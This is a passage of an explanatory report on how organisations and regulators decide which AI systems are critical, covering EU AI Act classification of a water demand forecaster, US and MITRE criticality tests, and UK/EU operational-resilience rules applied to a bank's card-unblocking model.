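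This is a good argument when a department is deciding whether to approve a single system. It helps less when the department can fix only one of two systems, because without a rule, whoever chooses will weigh the rights against each other privately. One reasonable rule would be to compare each system's worst-rated right first and then, if those ratings are equal, the number of rights at that level. This keeps a very high rating visible and doesn't treat the levels as quantities.

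Cox's objections still apply when ratings use words instead of numbers. The assessor still has to combine likelihood and severity within each right, and a table of words can hide as much as a table of scores. If likelihood includes the number of people affected, a harm that often affects a few people could get the same likelihood as one that would rarely happen but affect everyone, although the two need different protection. The likelihood also depends on whom the assessor counts. The harm may seem unlikely across all applicants because very few have the rare illness, but it is close to certain for those who do.

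Mantelero told APDCAT that he chose four levels because people given three or five tend to use the middle one as a catch-all. Leaving out the middle level is sensible if the assessor has evidence and is avoiding a decision. But it also forces an assessor who doesn't know to choose the upper or lower half of the scale, and a reader can't tell that "medium" was a guess unless the assessor says so.

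### When nobody knows the likelihood

Guesses are hard to avoid with a new or newly updated model, which has no record of failures yet.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting estimates from people who know the system. A facilitator asks each expert separately, so that they don't influence one another, for a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer and for their reasons. Many people give ranges that are too narrow, so the facilitator may test them beforehand on questions with known answers. After giving their separate estimates, the experts compare their reasons and can revise their ranges.

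Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a long supplier outage at 1% and another at 20%. Averaging them gives 10.5%, a figure neither believes. It would be better to ask why they differ, since one may have considered only technical faults while the other included a contract dispute or bankruptcy. Experts can also agree and be wrong, especially if they all rely on the supplier's account of its own system.

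*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ranks with ranges of real quantities and with probability distributions, which show how likely each value in a range is. For the supplier outage, a 1% to 20% chance means an average of 0.7 to 14 delayed patients a year. That range is too wide to rank the outage against the frozen screen, which delays an average of 3.5 a year.

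An outage that delays 70 patients ranks above the frozen screen if it has more than a 5% chance of happening in a given year. So the experts only have to judge whether such an outage is likely to happen more often than once every 20 years, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure. If they can't judge that, the service may have to rank the failures without using likelihood.

### Ranking by consequence

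Ranking failures by consequence alone has advantages. An ambulance service can learn a lot about the consequences of losing its AI by switching it off during a quiet hour, but no short test will reveal the chance of an event that happens once in 20 years. The service also doesn't need to know which cause is most likely if one fallback covers many of them. Dispatchers who can rank calls by hand are prepared for a power cut, a cyberattack or a bankrupt supplier. Likelihood is also easy to understate, because a manager who wants to launch a system can call its worst failure "remote" and nobody can prove otherwise until it happens.

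When severity is rated without likelihood, almost any failure can be imagined as catastrophic. A dictation tool could mishear a dose, or a rota tool could leave no crews on New Year's Eve. Even a billing error could lead to a death, if a patient wrongly sent an enormous bill was later too afraid of the cost to call an ambulance. If all of these go in the top class, the ranking no longer helps anyone decide what to protect. Organisations may also spend money on dramatic failures that never happen, while daily ones such as missed sepsis cases continue. Mantelero criticises a Dutch assessment model for rating seriousness without likelihood, and US agencies omitted likelihood from assessments of AI in critical sectors.

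A service can limit the problem by using the same scenarios for every system. For example, it could ask what would happen if each system stopped for 24 hours, and then if each gave wrong answers for 24 hours, with the staff and fallbacks that exist today. It could also count how many more things must go wrong before somebody is seriously hurt. With the frozen ranking, only one more thing must go wrong, which is that staff fail to rank calls by hand. With the billing AI, the patient must believe the bill, have an emergency before anyone corrects it, and decide not to call. This count brings back likelihood in a rough form, but staff can debate each step without inventing a percentage.

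Severity and likelihood also help with different decisions. The ambulance service could provide a fallback for every system whose loss would soon endanger patients, however unlikely that loss seems. It could then use what it knows about likelihood to decide how much to spend on preventing each failure. Aviation is stricter and sets numerical limits on how likely the most severe failures may be, but a service with a year-old model has too little data to show it meets such a limit.

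## Which uses of AI are treated as critical, and by what test?

An ambulance service can rank its AI systems by asking its own staff how they would manage without them. A government can't do that for every waterworks and hospital in the country, so it needs a general test for which uses of AI are critical enough to bring extra duties. There are three main kinds of test:

- **Sectors.** Officials list the parts of the economy that matter most, such as water and electricity, and cover AI used there.
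- **Effects on individuals.** They look at how much an AI's output can change someone's life, for example by deciding who gets a loan.
- **Loss of a function.** They start from something society needs, such as clean water, and work out what would happen if it stopped.

The same system can be critical under one of these tests and ordinary under another.

### A forecaster that became essential

Suppose a town uses 20 million litres of water a day. Its water company pumps water into a storage tank at night, when electricity is cheap, and the town empties the tank during the day. The company buys an AI model to predict the next day's demand.

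In the first year, the company fills the tank to 30 million litres every night, whatever the forecast, and uses the model only to choose the cheapest hours for pumping. By the fourth year it trusts the model enough to store just 10% more than the forecast. It has also stopped staffing the control room at weekends.

On a hot Saturday in the fourth year, the model predicts that the town will use 20 million litres, but the town uses 26 million. The tank is 4 million litres short, so taps and fire hydrants run dry unless somebody notices in time and starts the pumps early. In the first year, the same error would have left 4 million litres in the tank.

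The model and its error are the same in both years, but the model's criticality (how much an essential service would suffer if it failed) has risen from almost nothing to a dangerous level. It rose because the model's substitutability fell, meaning the company no longer has an easy way to carry on without a good forecast.

### The EU's infrastructure category

A system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that need an independent safety check, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. A demand forecaster could qualify only under Annex III.

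The infrastructure category, which the 2024 Act exempted from the fundamental rights assessment, covers AI used in water supply and other services, but only if the AI is intended for use as a "safety component". Being used in water supply is therefore not enough to make the forecaster high-risk from its first day. Most of the argument is about what "safety component" means.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the term "safety component". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a danger, limiting the harm, or supervising another safety system. Tools used only to improve efficiency, cut costs, or provide cybersecurity don't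 qualify.

The organisation using the AI must also be a "critical entity" under a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software might therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one nearby. The supplier is responsible for classifying the system, but the classification can depend on the customer's status, and McCann FitzGerald notes that the customer need not disclose it. Instead of disclosing its status, a customer can require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

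The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for companies, gives an idea of where the line falls.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor; a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | No example given |
| Road traffic | A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | A system that analyses traffic flow but doesn't change the lights |
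| Electricity | A tool that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasts of demand or of imbalances on the grid |
| Digital infrastructure | A fire alarm controller in a data centre | A tool that predicts network load |

The closest match for the water forecaster is the electricity demand forecaster, which the Commission doesn't treat as critical because other systems handle the core safety functions. That reasoning applies in the water company's first year, when a full tank protects the town from a bad forecast, but not in the fourth, when the forecast determines how full the tank is.

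The example of grid imbalances is harder to accept. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead operators, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still leaves the system out because it sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. By the same reasoning, the water forecaster would probably be left out even in its fourth year, since a bad forecast causes harm only through the pumping schedule and the tank.

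Another excluded tool warns a grid's control centre of coming outages. The Commission correctly argues that a false warning would not cause an outage, but a missed warning could matter a great deal if the operators had stopped watching for trouble themselves. The Commission calls the tool one precaution among several, and so assumes that the others still exist.

### Necessary for safety or necessary for service

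The AI Act's explanation of safety components in critical infrastructure makes the category a poor guide to which AI systems the infrastructure depends on. *Recital 55*, as reproduced by DATUREX, describes these components as systems that protect people or physical infrastructure but are "not necessary" for the infrastructure to function. An emergency stop button, for example, protects workers, but the machine can run without it.

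Taken literally, the description makes a tool less likely to qualify the more the service depends on it. A forecasting tool that the water company can't run without therefore fits the description badly.

The examples don't apply the idea consistently. One high-risk tool recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, though the Commission points out that the bridges can be managed without it. The Commission gives much the same fact as a reason for not classing the traffic analysis tool as high-risk. The difference is presumably that the bridge tool adds protection and the traffic tool adds convenience. But the high-risk examples also include a translation tool that transport staff need to talk to drivers, which seems necessary for the service itself.

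The category is still a reasonable way to find AI that protects people from physical danger, but it wasn't designed to find AI that a service has come to rely on.

### Purpose and consequence

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, and the new wording gives the forecaster a better claim. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component can be a safety component in either of two ways:

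- by purpose, if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property
- by consequence, if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

The draft guidelines already made this distinction for products. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the test based on consequences can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

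The amendment also provides that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component. However, any AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if it would otherwise fall under this exclusion.

In its first year, the forecaster falls under the exclusion because it saves electricity and a mistake costs only money. In its fourth year, a mistake can leave a hospital or a fire crew without water, so the exception arguably applies.

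There are good arguments against this reading. Annex III still refers to AI *intended* for use as a safety component, and the supplier's intention hasn't changed. The European Parliament and Council also say they rewrote the definition because the old one risked making the high-risk category too wide, so they probably didn't intend the new one to bring in a demand forecast.

The forecaster probably remains outside the category, but the question is open. The Commission published its draft before the amendment became law, so the final guidelines may treat dangerous malfunctions differently. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

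Lawyers also disagree about the draft as a whole. SRD Rechtsanwälte says the draft significantly broadens the high-risk rules in practice, while William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, credits the Commission with resisting pressure to interpret them broadly. Both views are defensible because the draft is narrow on infrastructure and broad on general-purpose AI.

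Suppose a water company's engineers start asking a general chatbot how to set the pumps. If the chatbot's supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Ruling them out in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising encouraged them.

An otherwise high-risk system would remain high-risk even if an engineer approved every pumping schedule. SRD Rechtsanwälte also explain that if several AI components together materially influence a decision, the supplier has to assess them as one system. A forecaster sold with an AI pressure controller might therefore be high-risk even if the same forecaster sold alone was not.

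Under the Act, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's legal duties. This rule would cover a water company that turned its forecaster into a tool for detecting burst mains. It would probably not cover the company in the example, which has always used the model to predict demand and has only removed all its safeguards against a wrong prediction.

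### When the EU rules apply

The duties for high-risk AI have not started yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, partly because of a shortage of technical standards that suppliers could follow. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

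The guidelines still appear to be a draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation on them was due to close on 23 June 2026, but the Commission extended it by a month and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year.

If a type of AI system was already on the market before a cut-off date, the high-risk duties don't apply until its design changes significantly. The cut-off is 2 August 2026 in the European Commission's draft but 2 December 2027 according to McCann FitzGerald, so a company that introduces a system between those dates would need to check the amended Act. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

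For a privately owned water company, this exemption could last indefinitely, because storing less water and sending the weekend staff home do not change the model's design. Even if the forecaster counted as a safety component in its fourth year, the company could keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements.

### Adding to the list

The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year. In its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it considered 547 responses to a public consultation. Several responses proposed extending the infrastructure category beyond safety components to systems "integral to infrastructure reliability and continuity". That wording would fit the fourth-year forecaster almost exactly.

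The Commission decided only to monitor how widely such systems are used and what harm they cause, which was understandable because the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply and many member states thought it too early to change the list. To add a use, the Commission must show that it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. A review of the areas themselves isn't due until August 2028.

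For the review, the European Commission relied mainly on the OECD's incident monitor, which contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. But it acknowledged that the entries were often too brief to classify properly. One of its reasons for declining to add AI for independent learning was that it had found no incidents.

Basing the list of critical uses on past incidents is a fair way to avoid regulating imaginary problems, but it works less well for rare failures with severe consequences. A water company that has become dangerously dependent on an AI forecaster appears in no incident database until the forecaster fails in hot weather, so the list will tend to add such a system only after it has done harm.

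### Starting from functions

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 55 National Critical Functions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a project to help small operators of essential services, quotes CISA's definition, which covers any function whose disruption, corruption or dysfunction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

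The terms "corruption" and "dysfunction" are useful because they cover a service that keeps running but does its job badly. A treatment plant that delivers contaminated water without interruption would meet the definition.

A function also describes what has to continue without specifying who does it or with what equipment. Supplying water is on CISA's list, and someone tracing its dependencies could arrive at pumps, electricity, chemicals and a demand forecast. But the list doesn't map those dependencies, so a water company can't use it to decide whether its forecasting system matters more than its billing system.

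Fifty-five functions are also too many to treat as first priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology says, "When everything is critical, nothing is critical," and has picked out a much smaller group that it considers essential to life and health, including electricity, water, medical care and emergency management. One of its working groups is mapping which functions depend on one another and whose disruption would do the most damage. The project runs until 10 December 2026 and will publish its findings afterwards.

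### Starting from people

Under memorandum M-25-21, a US federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum doesn't apply to a town water company that uses an AI model, but it would apply to a federal agency that used the same model at waterworks it ran in a national park.

In the first year, the forecast is used only to schedule the pumps, which does not affect anyone's safety. By the fourth year, it is the principal basis for deciding how much water is available to campers and fire crews. The agency would then have trouble arguing that the model was not high-impact.

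The phrase "principal basis" works better here than the EU's "intended" because it depends on how staff use the forecast now, not on what the supplier intended when it sold the model. The agency would still have to notice that the use had changed. Nobody decided in the fourth year to make the forecast the principal basis for anything, and staff may still think of it as a way to save electricity.

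Tests based on effects on individuals also cover harms that occur while the function keeps running, such as the disability benefit model's wrongful refusals. The EU's high-risk list includes hiring, exams and credit scoring for this reason, even though a bank having to assess loans by hand would not cause a national crisis.

### MITRE's narrowing procedure

MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) combines sectors and functions in a single procedure. MITRE, a US research organisation that works with the government, wrote it while Congress was debating how to regulate AI. The procedure adapts a 2013 exercise in which officials identified the organisations where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. It has four steps:

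1. Begin with everything the government counts as critical infrastructure, which the US divides into 16 sectors.
2. Find the sectors that depend on AI, and the functions within them that AI makes possible.
3. Keep only the functions whose disruption would have unacceptable consequences.
4. Identify the hardware and software those functions rely on, and apply the security requirements there.

For the second step, MITRE suggests asking the government agencies responsible for each sector, because figures on AI use were not yet good enough. In the 2013 exercise, officials generally chose organisations that could not practically perform their vital functions without working computer systems. Applied to AI, this test gives different results for the water company's first and fourth years.

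The third step needs a threshold, such as a number of deaths or a level of economic damage. MITRE recommends setting it before deciding whether to use AI for a function, which makes it harder to adjust the threshold later to suit a system somebody already wants. It concedes that any number is partly arbitrary and prefers to reuse the government's existing thresholds for consistency. But those thresholds are not public, so a water company couldn't check itself against them.

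Assessors only have to judge whether the consequences are of roughly the right size, so they don't need detailed scenarios and avoid many of the problems with precise ratings.

In its first year, the forecaster fails the second step because the company could easily pump without it. In its fourth year, it passes that step but probably fails the third, because a day without water would be serious for the town but wouldn't debilitate the United States. If the town council ran the same procedure and set its threshold at any loss of water to the local hospital, the forecaster would be critical.

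The local and national answers can both be right. As MITRE observes, infrastructure is always critical *for* somebody, and a national threshold is meant to direct scarce national resources. But a local operator may wrongly take the national answer to mean that it needn't prepare for a failure. A national assessor who looks at one town at a time could wrongly conclude that a failure matters only locally, even if hundreds of companies rely on the same wrong forecast for a heatwave.

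MITRE wrote the procedure for cyberattacks, so a model that gets the weather wrong without being attacked isn't strictly within its scope. The steps work just as well for ordinary failures, because an empty tank has the same consequences whether an attack or an error emptied it. Identifying the critical organisations is only a first step. MITRE reports that after a decade of voluntary guidance, US infrastructure still had no common minimum of cybersecurity practices.

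### Where the tests disagree

These are the results for the forecaster. Several are judgements that a regulator might not share.

| Test | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Sector alone | Critical | Critical |
| EU infrastructure category, following the draft examples | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| EU rule on dangerous malfunctions | Not a safety component | Arguably a safety component |
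| CISA's functions | Water supply is critical, the forecaster is unrated | The same |
| M-25-21, if a federal agency ran the waterworks | Not high-impact | Probably high-impact |
| MITRE's procedure, national threshold | Not critical, because the company can do without it | Not critical, because the harm is too local |
| MITRE's procedure, town's threshold | Not critical, because the company can do without it | Critical |

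The sector test gives the same result in both years because the sector is water in both. The EU's draft examples probably do too, because they depend on the type of tool. The result changes only under tests that require the assessor to consider what the company does with the forecast or what would happen if it were wrong.

### Predictable lists and changing dependence

A test that accounts for dependence would be hard to use as law, even though it sounds clearly better. A supplier needs to know before it sells a product whether the product is high-risk, since that affects how it designs, tests and documents it. If the answer depended on each customer's staffing, the supplier would have no way of knowing. The same forecasting system could be high-risk in one town and not in the next, and its status could change when a weekend operator retired.

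A regulator can also check a product against a list far more easily than it can check dependence. It can read the product's manual and sales brochure in an afternoon. To check dependence, it would have to visit the waterworks and find out whether anyone there could still set the pumps without a forecast. A company that wanted to avoid the extra duties could claim that its staff still knew how.

Classifying AI uses as critical by their purpose encourages different behaviour from classifying them by how much users depend on them. Under a purpose test, a supplier can try to avoid the category by describing its product carefully, which is why the European Commission wants to look at advertising as well as the small print. Under a dependence test, the surest way to avoid the category is to maintain a backup, such as a full tank and someone who can work the pumps without the AI, and regulators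 should welcome that.

The list also becomes less accurate as a system ages. When the system is new, the customer still uses it much as the supplier described. Later, the customer finds more uses for it, trusts it more and gives up the alternatives. A company that checked the list at the start and saw that its forecaster wasn't on it has little reason to check again.

It would make sense for the list to settle what suppliers must do, since they need a firm answer in advance. Companies that run essential services could separately have to record any AI they could not go a day without, and update the record whenever they cut staff, stocks or spare capacity. They already have this information or can get it cheaply, and a regulator could check a few entries by asking for a demonstration.

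The EU's new rule on dangerous malfunctions could help identify critical uses of AI, but only if someone applies it at the right time. If a supplier assesses an AI forecaster only once, before selling it, the assessment will cover only the first year of use.

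## How does an organisation find the AI it cannot do without?

The water company could have found out how much it relied on its forecaster by working out what a wrong forecast would do on a hot Saturday. Continuity planners have a standard method for this, called business impact analysis. They start from the services an organisation provides and work back to whatever those services depend on, so they can find an AI system that nobody thought was important.

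### Business impact analysis step by step

Suppose a bank blocks customers' cards when it suspects fraud. When a customer asks to have a card unblocked, an AI model checks the customer's identity and recent spending, then either unblocks the card or refuses. The bank's planners would go through the usual four steps.

The assessment begins with a list of the services the bank's customers receive, such as "unblocking cards", rather than departments such as "the fraud department". *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes the starting point as "what must go right" for an organisation to fulfil its mission.

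Next, planners map the people, software, data, premises and suppliers that each service depends on. Quinn and colleagues' method gives these assets the same priority as the functions they support. That is a sensible default but too crude for AI, where planners also have to judge how much each component contributes to the service. A tool that corrects the spelling in the bank's replies supports the same service as the model that unblocks cards, but customers would hardly notice if the spelling tool stopped working.

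Then they estimate how the harm grows with time.

| Length of outage | Unblocking cards | Mortgage applications | Marketing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Some customers can't pay for petrol or a meal | No harm | No harm |
| 1 day | Thousands can't buy food or medicine | Minor delays | No harm |
| 1 week | Customers leave the bank | Some buyers lose the house they wanted | Fewer sales |

Finally, they set recovery targets. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, a manual from the US standards agency, uses three. The maximum tolerable downtime is how long the organisation can accept losing a process. The recovery time objective is the deadline for restoring a system, and it normally has to be shorter because staff then need time to clear the backlog. The recovery point objective is how out of date the restored data may be. If the bank can accept losing 15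 minutes of requests, it has to copy them at least every 15 minutes. In the manual's example, four office processes can stop for between 30 and 72 hours, but one of the components they run on must be back within 12 hours.

Quinn and colleagues advise planners to assume the worst timing, such as a shop's website failing on the busiest day of the year. Wasim (2025), in *When AI Fails, Everything Fails Differently*, imagines an AI pricing engine that multiplies a retailer's prices by ten on Black Friday. Planners who considered only downtime would miss this failure, because the engine is still running. Quinn and colleagues want the analysis to cover corrupted information and systems that keep running in a diminished state, as well as outages.

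### Important business services and impact tolerances

UK regulators require banks and insurers to do much of this. *Operational resilience* sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms, has expected since March 2022. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* contains the matching rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers.

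A firm must first identify its important business services. The PRA defines these as services to identifiable outside users that, if disrupted, could threaten the firm itself, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability. The PRA expects the list to be fairly short. Payroll doesn't qualify, since only the firm's own staff use it. But if traders can't complete a trade until the risk department clears it, the clearance is part of the trading service and has to be resilient too. By the same reasoning, the bank's model is part of the card-unblocking service, even if an outside company runs the model.

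The FCA tells firms to consider how vulnerable their clients are, how urgently they need the service and whether they could get it elsewhere. For example, a customer can buy foreign currency from another bank, but only the bank that issued a card can unblock it.

The firm sets an impact tolerance for each important service. The PRA requires every tolerance to include a length of time, and firms can add other measures, such as the number of transactions interrupted. The PRA suggests that firms imagine the service is unavailable for a certain period, judge the harm, and then try longer periods until the harm becomes unacceptable. Firms must assume that the disruption happens and ignore its cause and probability. The bank can therefore set a tolerance without knowing how likely its AI supplier is to fail, which it probably couldn't estimate.

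Firms that answer to both regulators may need two tolerances for one service. In the PRA's example, a company that looks after securities for investment managers decides that its customers would suffer after six hours of disruption and that its soundness would be at risk after eight. It can work to the six-hour limit, as long as it has considered both limits.

Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The FCA lists corrupted data and the loss of a critical supplier among the scenarios to consider, and it expects firms to report any breach of a tolerance. The PRA wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to breach their tolerances, so that their boards learn where the limits are. Neither regulator defines "plausible" precisely, so firms could be too optimistic when choosing scenarios, though the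 PRA suggests drawing them from past incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors and countries.

### How long the bank has

A rough calculation shows whether the bank could cope. Suppose 1,000 requests to unblock cards arrive each hour, and staff can handle 300 an hour without the model. The bank decides that it can tolerate a backlog of 2,800, because the last person in a queue that long would already wait more than nine hours. The backlog grows by 700 an hour, so the time to a breach is

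2,800 ÷ (1,000 − 300) = 4 hours.

The bank has four hours on an ordinary day. Both regulators want tolerances to hold at peak times too, and if 1,500 requests an hour arrive just before Christmas, the bank has only 2 hours and 20 minutes. If staff need an hour on an ordinary day to notice the failure and get to their desks, 1,000 requests pile up before anyone deals with one, and the breach comes after about 3 hours and 34 minutes.

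Extra staff help little at first. If the bank could handle 600 requests an hour instead of 300, it would have seven hours instead of four. Handling another 300 an hour would extend that to 28 hours, because the backlog would then grow by only 100 an hour. To get through a 24-hour outage, the bank would need to handle 884 requests an hour, nearly three times its present capacity. It might do better to reduce the number of requests, for example by blocking fewer cards while the model is down.

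The calculation also gives a recovery time objective. Suppose the restored model can handle 1,500 requests an hour, which reduces the backlog by 500 an hour. Every hour of downtime adds 700 requests, which take 1.4 hours to clear. If the bank wants service back to normal within eight hours of the failure, it has to restore the model within 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is sooner than the backlog limit requires.

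These figures assume that requests arrive evenly and that tired staff work as fast in the fourth hour as in the first. They also depend on the tolerance of 2,800, which is a judgement about how much inconvenience customers should have to bear. Because that judgement is now explicit, the bank's board can debate it when deciding whether to approve the tolerance.

### The EU's parallel duties

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, has similar aims but concentrates on technology. Firms must classify and document the business functions that technology supports, map their critical systems and data, and identify every process that depends on an outside technology supplier. They must review this classification at least yearly. They must also carry out a business impact analysis and design their systems in line with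 it, with backups for all critical components.

Impact tolerance has a smaller role under DORA than in the UK, where regulators build their rules around a tolerance for each important service. DORA requires firms to analyse their tolerance for technology disruptions as part of a wider strategy. It relies more on recovery objectives, and technical standards that the European Union adopted in 2024 set some of these directly. For example, central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets so that a trade survives if either side defaults, must recover critical functions within two hours.

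DORA also requires a firm to consider whether it could easily replace a supplier before signing a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function. The firm must also tell its regulator when a function has become critical or important. A similar reporting duty for water companies might have brought the forecaster to a regulator's attention by its fourth year, if somebody at the company had noticed the change.

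### Why AI is missing from the map

Shelby notes that the FCA applies its resilience rules to AI as it does to any other technology, and that under DORA an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology. Planners can still leave AI off the map because they don't know it is there.

Suppliers often add AI to products an organisation has already bought. The bank's map might list a "case management system" bought five years ago. If the supplier adds a model that reads each request and recommends a decision, the bank's staff may soon depend on it while the entry on the map stays the same. DORA's compulsory register of technology contracts would include the supplier, but the bank could complete the entry without learning that the product now contains a model. Such additions are likely to become more common. Risk and Resilience Hub cites a projection by the research firm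 Gartner that 40% of business applications would include AI agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026.

Staff also add AI themselves, in steps too small for anyone to record as a service. A team might use a language model to read customers' identity documents, replacing a form that clerks used to fill in. The PRA expects firms to update their maps every year, or sooner after a significant change, but the team may not consider this change significant. A year later, the clerks who knew how to check the documents may have moved to other jobs.

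The planners may not know about an AI system even when others at the bank do. Shelby writes that the people who assess models for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with those responsible for resilience. The bank could have a thorough file on how the card model treats different customers but no record that unblocking cards depends on the model. The problem is credible, but Shelby gives no figures for how often firms miss AI in these ways.

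The bank could look for AI it has overlooked by asking the people who do each step what they would do if a particular screen went blank. It could also check invoices and network traffic for connections to AI suppliers, and ask its software suppliers which of their products contain AI. When it finds a model, it needs to map what the model depends on. Risk and Resilience Hub lists the model's version, data and instructions, the systems it can reach, and the quality of its inputs. It also recommends involving the people who look after the models and data, whom planners traditionally leave out.

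### Criticality and substitutability

Once the bank has a list, it has to decide which AI needs the most attention. Shelby proposes a matrix that compares criticality with substitutability. He rates criticality simply as high or low and divides substitutability into three classes:

- **Substitutable.** Another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable.** The service could revert to a reduced or non-AI route, such as manual work or fixed rules, within its impact tolerance.
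- **Irreducible.** There is no workable fallback, so the service stops if the AI does.

| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High criticality** | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| **Low criticality** | Tier 4 | Presumably Tier 4 | Tier 3 |

Shelby calls Tier 1 the "danger zone". A firm should make sure its board knows about these systems, obtain assurances from the supplier, plan how it would leave that supplier, and try to make the AI easier to replace. In Tier 2, it should set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse doing so. In Tier 3, it should watch for the AI spreading into more important work. Tier 4 needs only ordinary monitoring. His list leaves out degradable AI of low criticality, but it would be odd to treat such systems more strictly than Tier 4.

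The card model's class depends on how long the outage lasts. Staff can take over for four hours, so the model is degradable in a two-hour outage but irreducible in a two-day one. An assessor who considered only a short outage would put it in Tier 2 and might leave the bank badly exposed. The bank should therefore do the backlog calculation before it uses the matrix, and record the outage length on which the rating is based.

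Shelby applies the matrix to three cases at an imagined financial firm. In the first, an AI assistant answers customers' initial queries. It is highly critical, but it is in Tier 2 because the firm's contact centre still has enough staff to handle the volume. Managers may see the assistant doing well and cut the contact centre. Each cut would look like a saving, but together the cuts would move the assistant towards Tier 1, even if its software stayed the same.

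His payment-monitoring model replaced a set of fixed rules. If the firm has dismantled the old system and has no other way to monitor payments, the model is in Tier 1. Even without an outage, it could drift until it let suspicious payments through or stopped legitimate ones. The firm could keep an up-to-date version of the old rules as a fallback, which would be less accurate than the model but much better than nothing. A team that judged the model only on accuracy would have little reason to pay for maintaining those rules.

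The last case is a single outside supplier whose model runs the customer assistant and several internal tools, and analyses new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all at once if the supplier failed. Contact centre staff might be the planned fallback for both the assistant and the document analysis, and they can't do both jobs. Shelby therefore recommends assessing each supplier separately, including everything that depends on it. A firm can't tell from its own records how many other firms rely on the same supplier.

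The matrix is a proposal, and all three cases are stylised. Shelby reports no trial in a real firm, so nobody yet knows whether planners who use it find dependencies they would otherwise have missed, or whether two planners would put the same system in the same tier. He acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative and suggests scoring substitutability by the time and effort a replacement would take. The matrix is still useful for organising a discussion, mainly because it considers how easily an AI system could be replaced as well as how important it is.

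### A tolerance for wrong answers

The bank's four-hour tolerance offers no protection if the model keeps running but starts unblocking cards for thieves. Shelby argues that the resilience rules were not designed to detect this kind of silent degradation, and he proposes extending tolerances to cover correctness. The rules may need less extending than he suggests, because the PRA already states that a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance. The European Union's technical standards also require recovery plans to consider scenarios where a critical function's quality falls to an unacceptable level. But neither sets a maximum level of error, so a firm could comply on paper while measuring only downtime.

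Suppose the card model normally gets 1% of its decisions wrong, or ten an hour, and the bank decides to accept up to 400 extra wrong decisions in any one incident. A faulty update raises the error rate to 5%. That adds 40 wrong decisions an hour, so the bank breaches its tolerance after ten hours.

To notice a fault in time, staff could recheck a random sample of 200 decisions and suspend the model if at least six were wrong. They would catch a 5% error rate about 94% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm at the normal error rate would be under 2%. But if they rechecked 20 decisions an hour, the sample would take ten hours and the alarm would come too late. At 60 an hour, it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and a fault that began when the sampling did would cause about 133 extra errors in that time. Rechecking at this rate would take up a fifth of the staff's capacity and produce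 a false alarm roughly every nine days.

Suspending the model starts the four-hour countdown for downtime, so the bank may have to choose which tolerance to breach. The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, and doesn't want a tolerance to force a firm into a bad decision. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm may resume a degraded service if the benefits outweigh the harm of keeping it suspended. For example, the bank could let the model unblock cards for small purchases only, while staff handle other requests.

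All this is harder when the model belongs to a supplier who reveals little about it. If the error rate rises, the bank can't easily tell whether the supplier has changed the model or customers have changed their behaviour. Shelby suggests regularly running a fixed set of cases with known answers through a model. That should reveal many changes to the model, but not a change in customers, because the test cases stay the same. If the model is built into a larger product, the bank may be unable to submit test cases.

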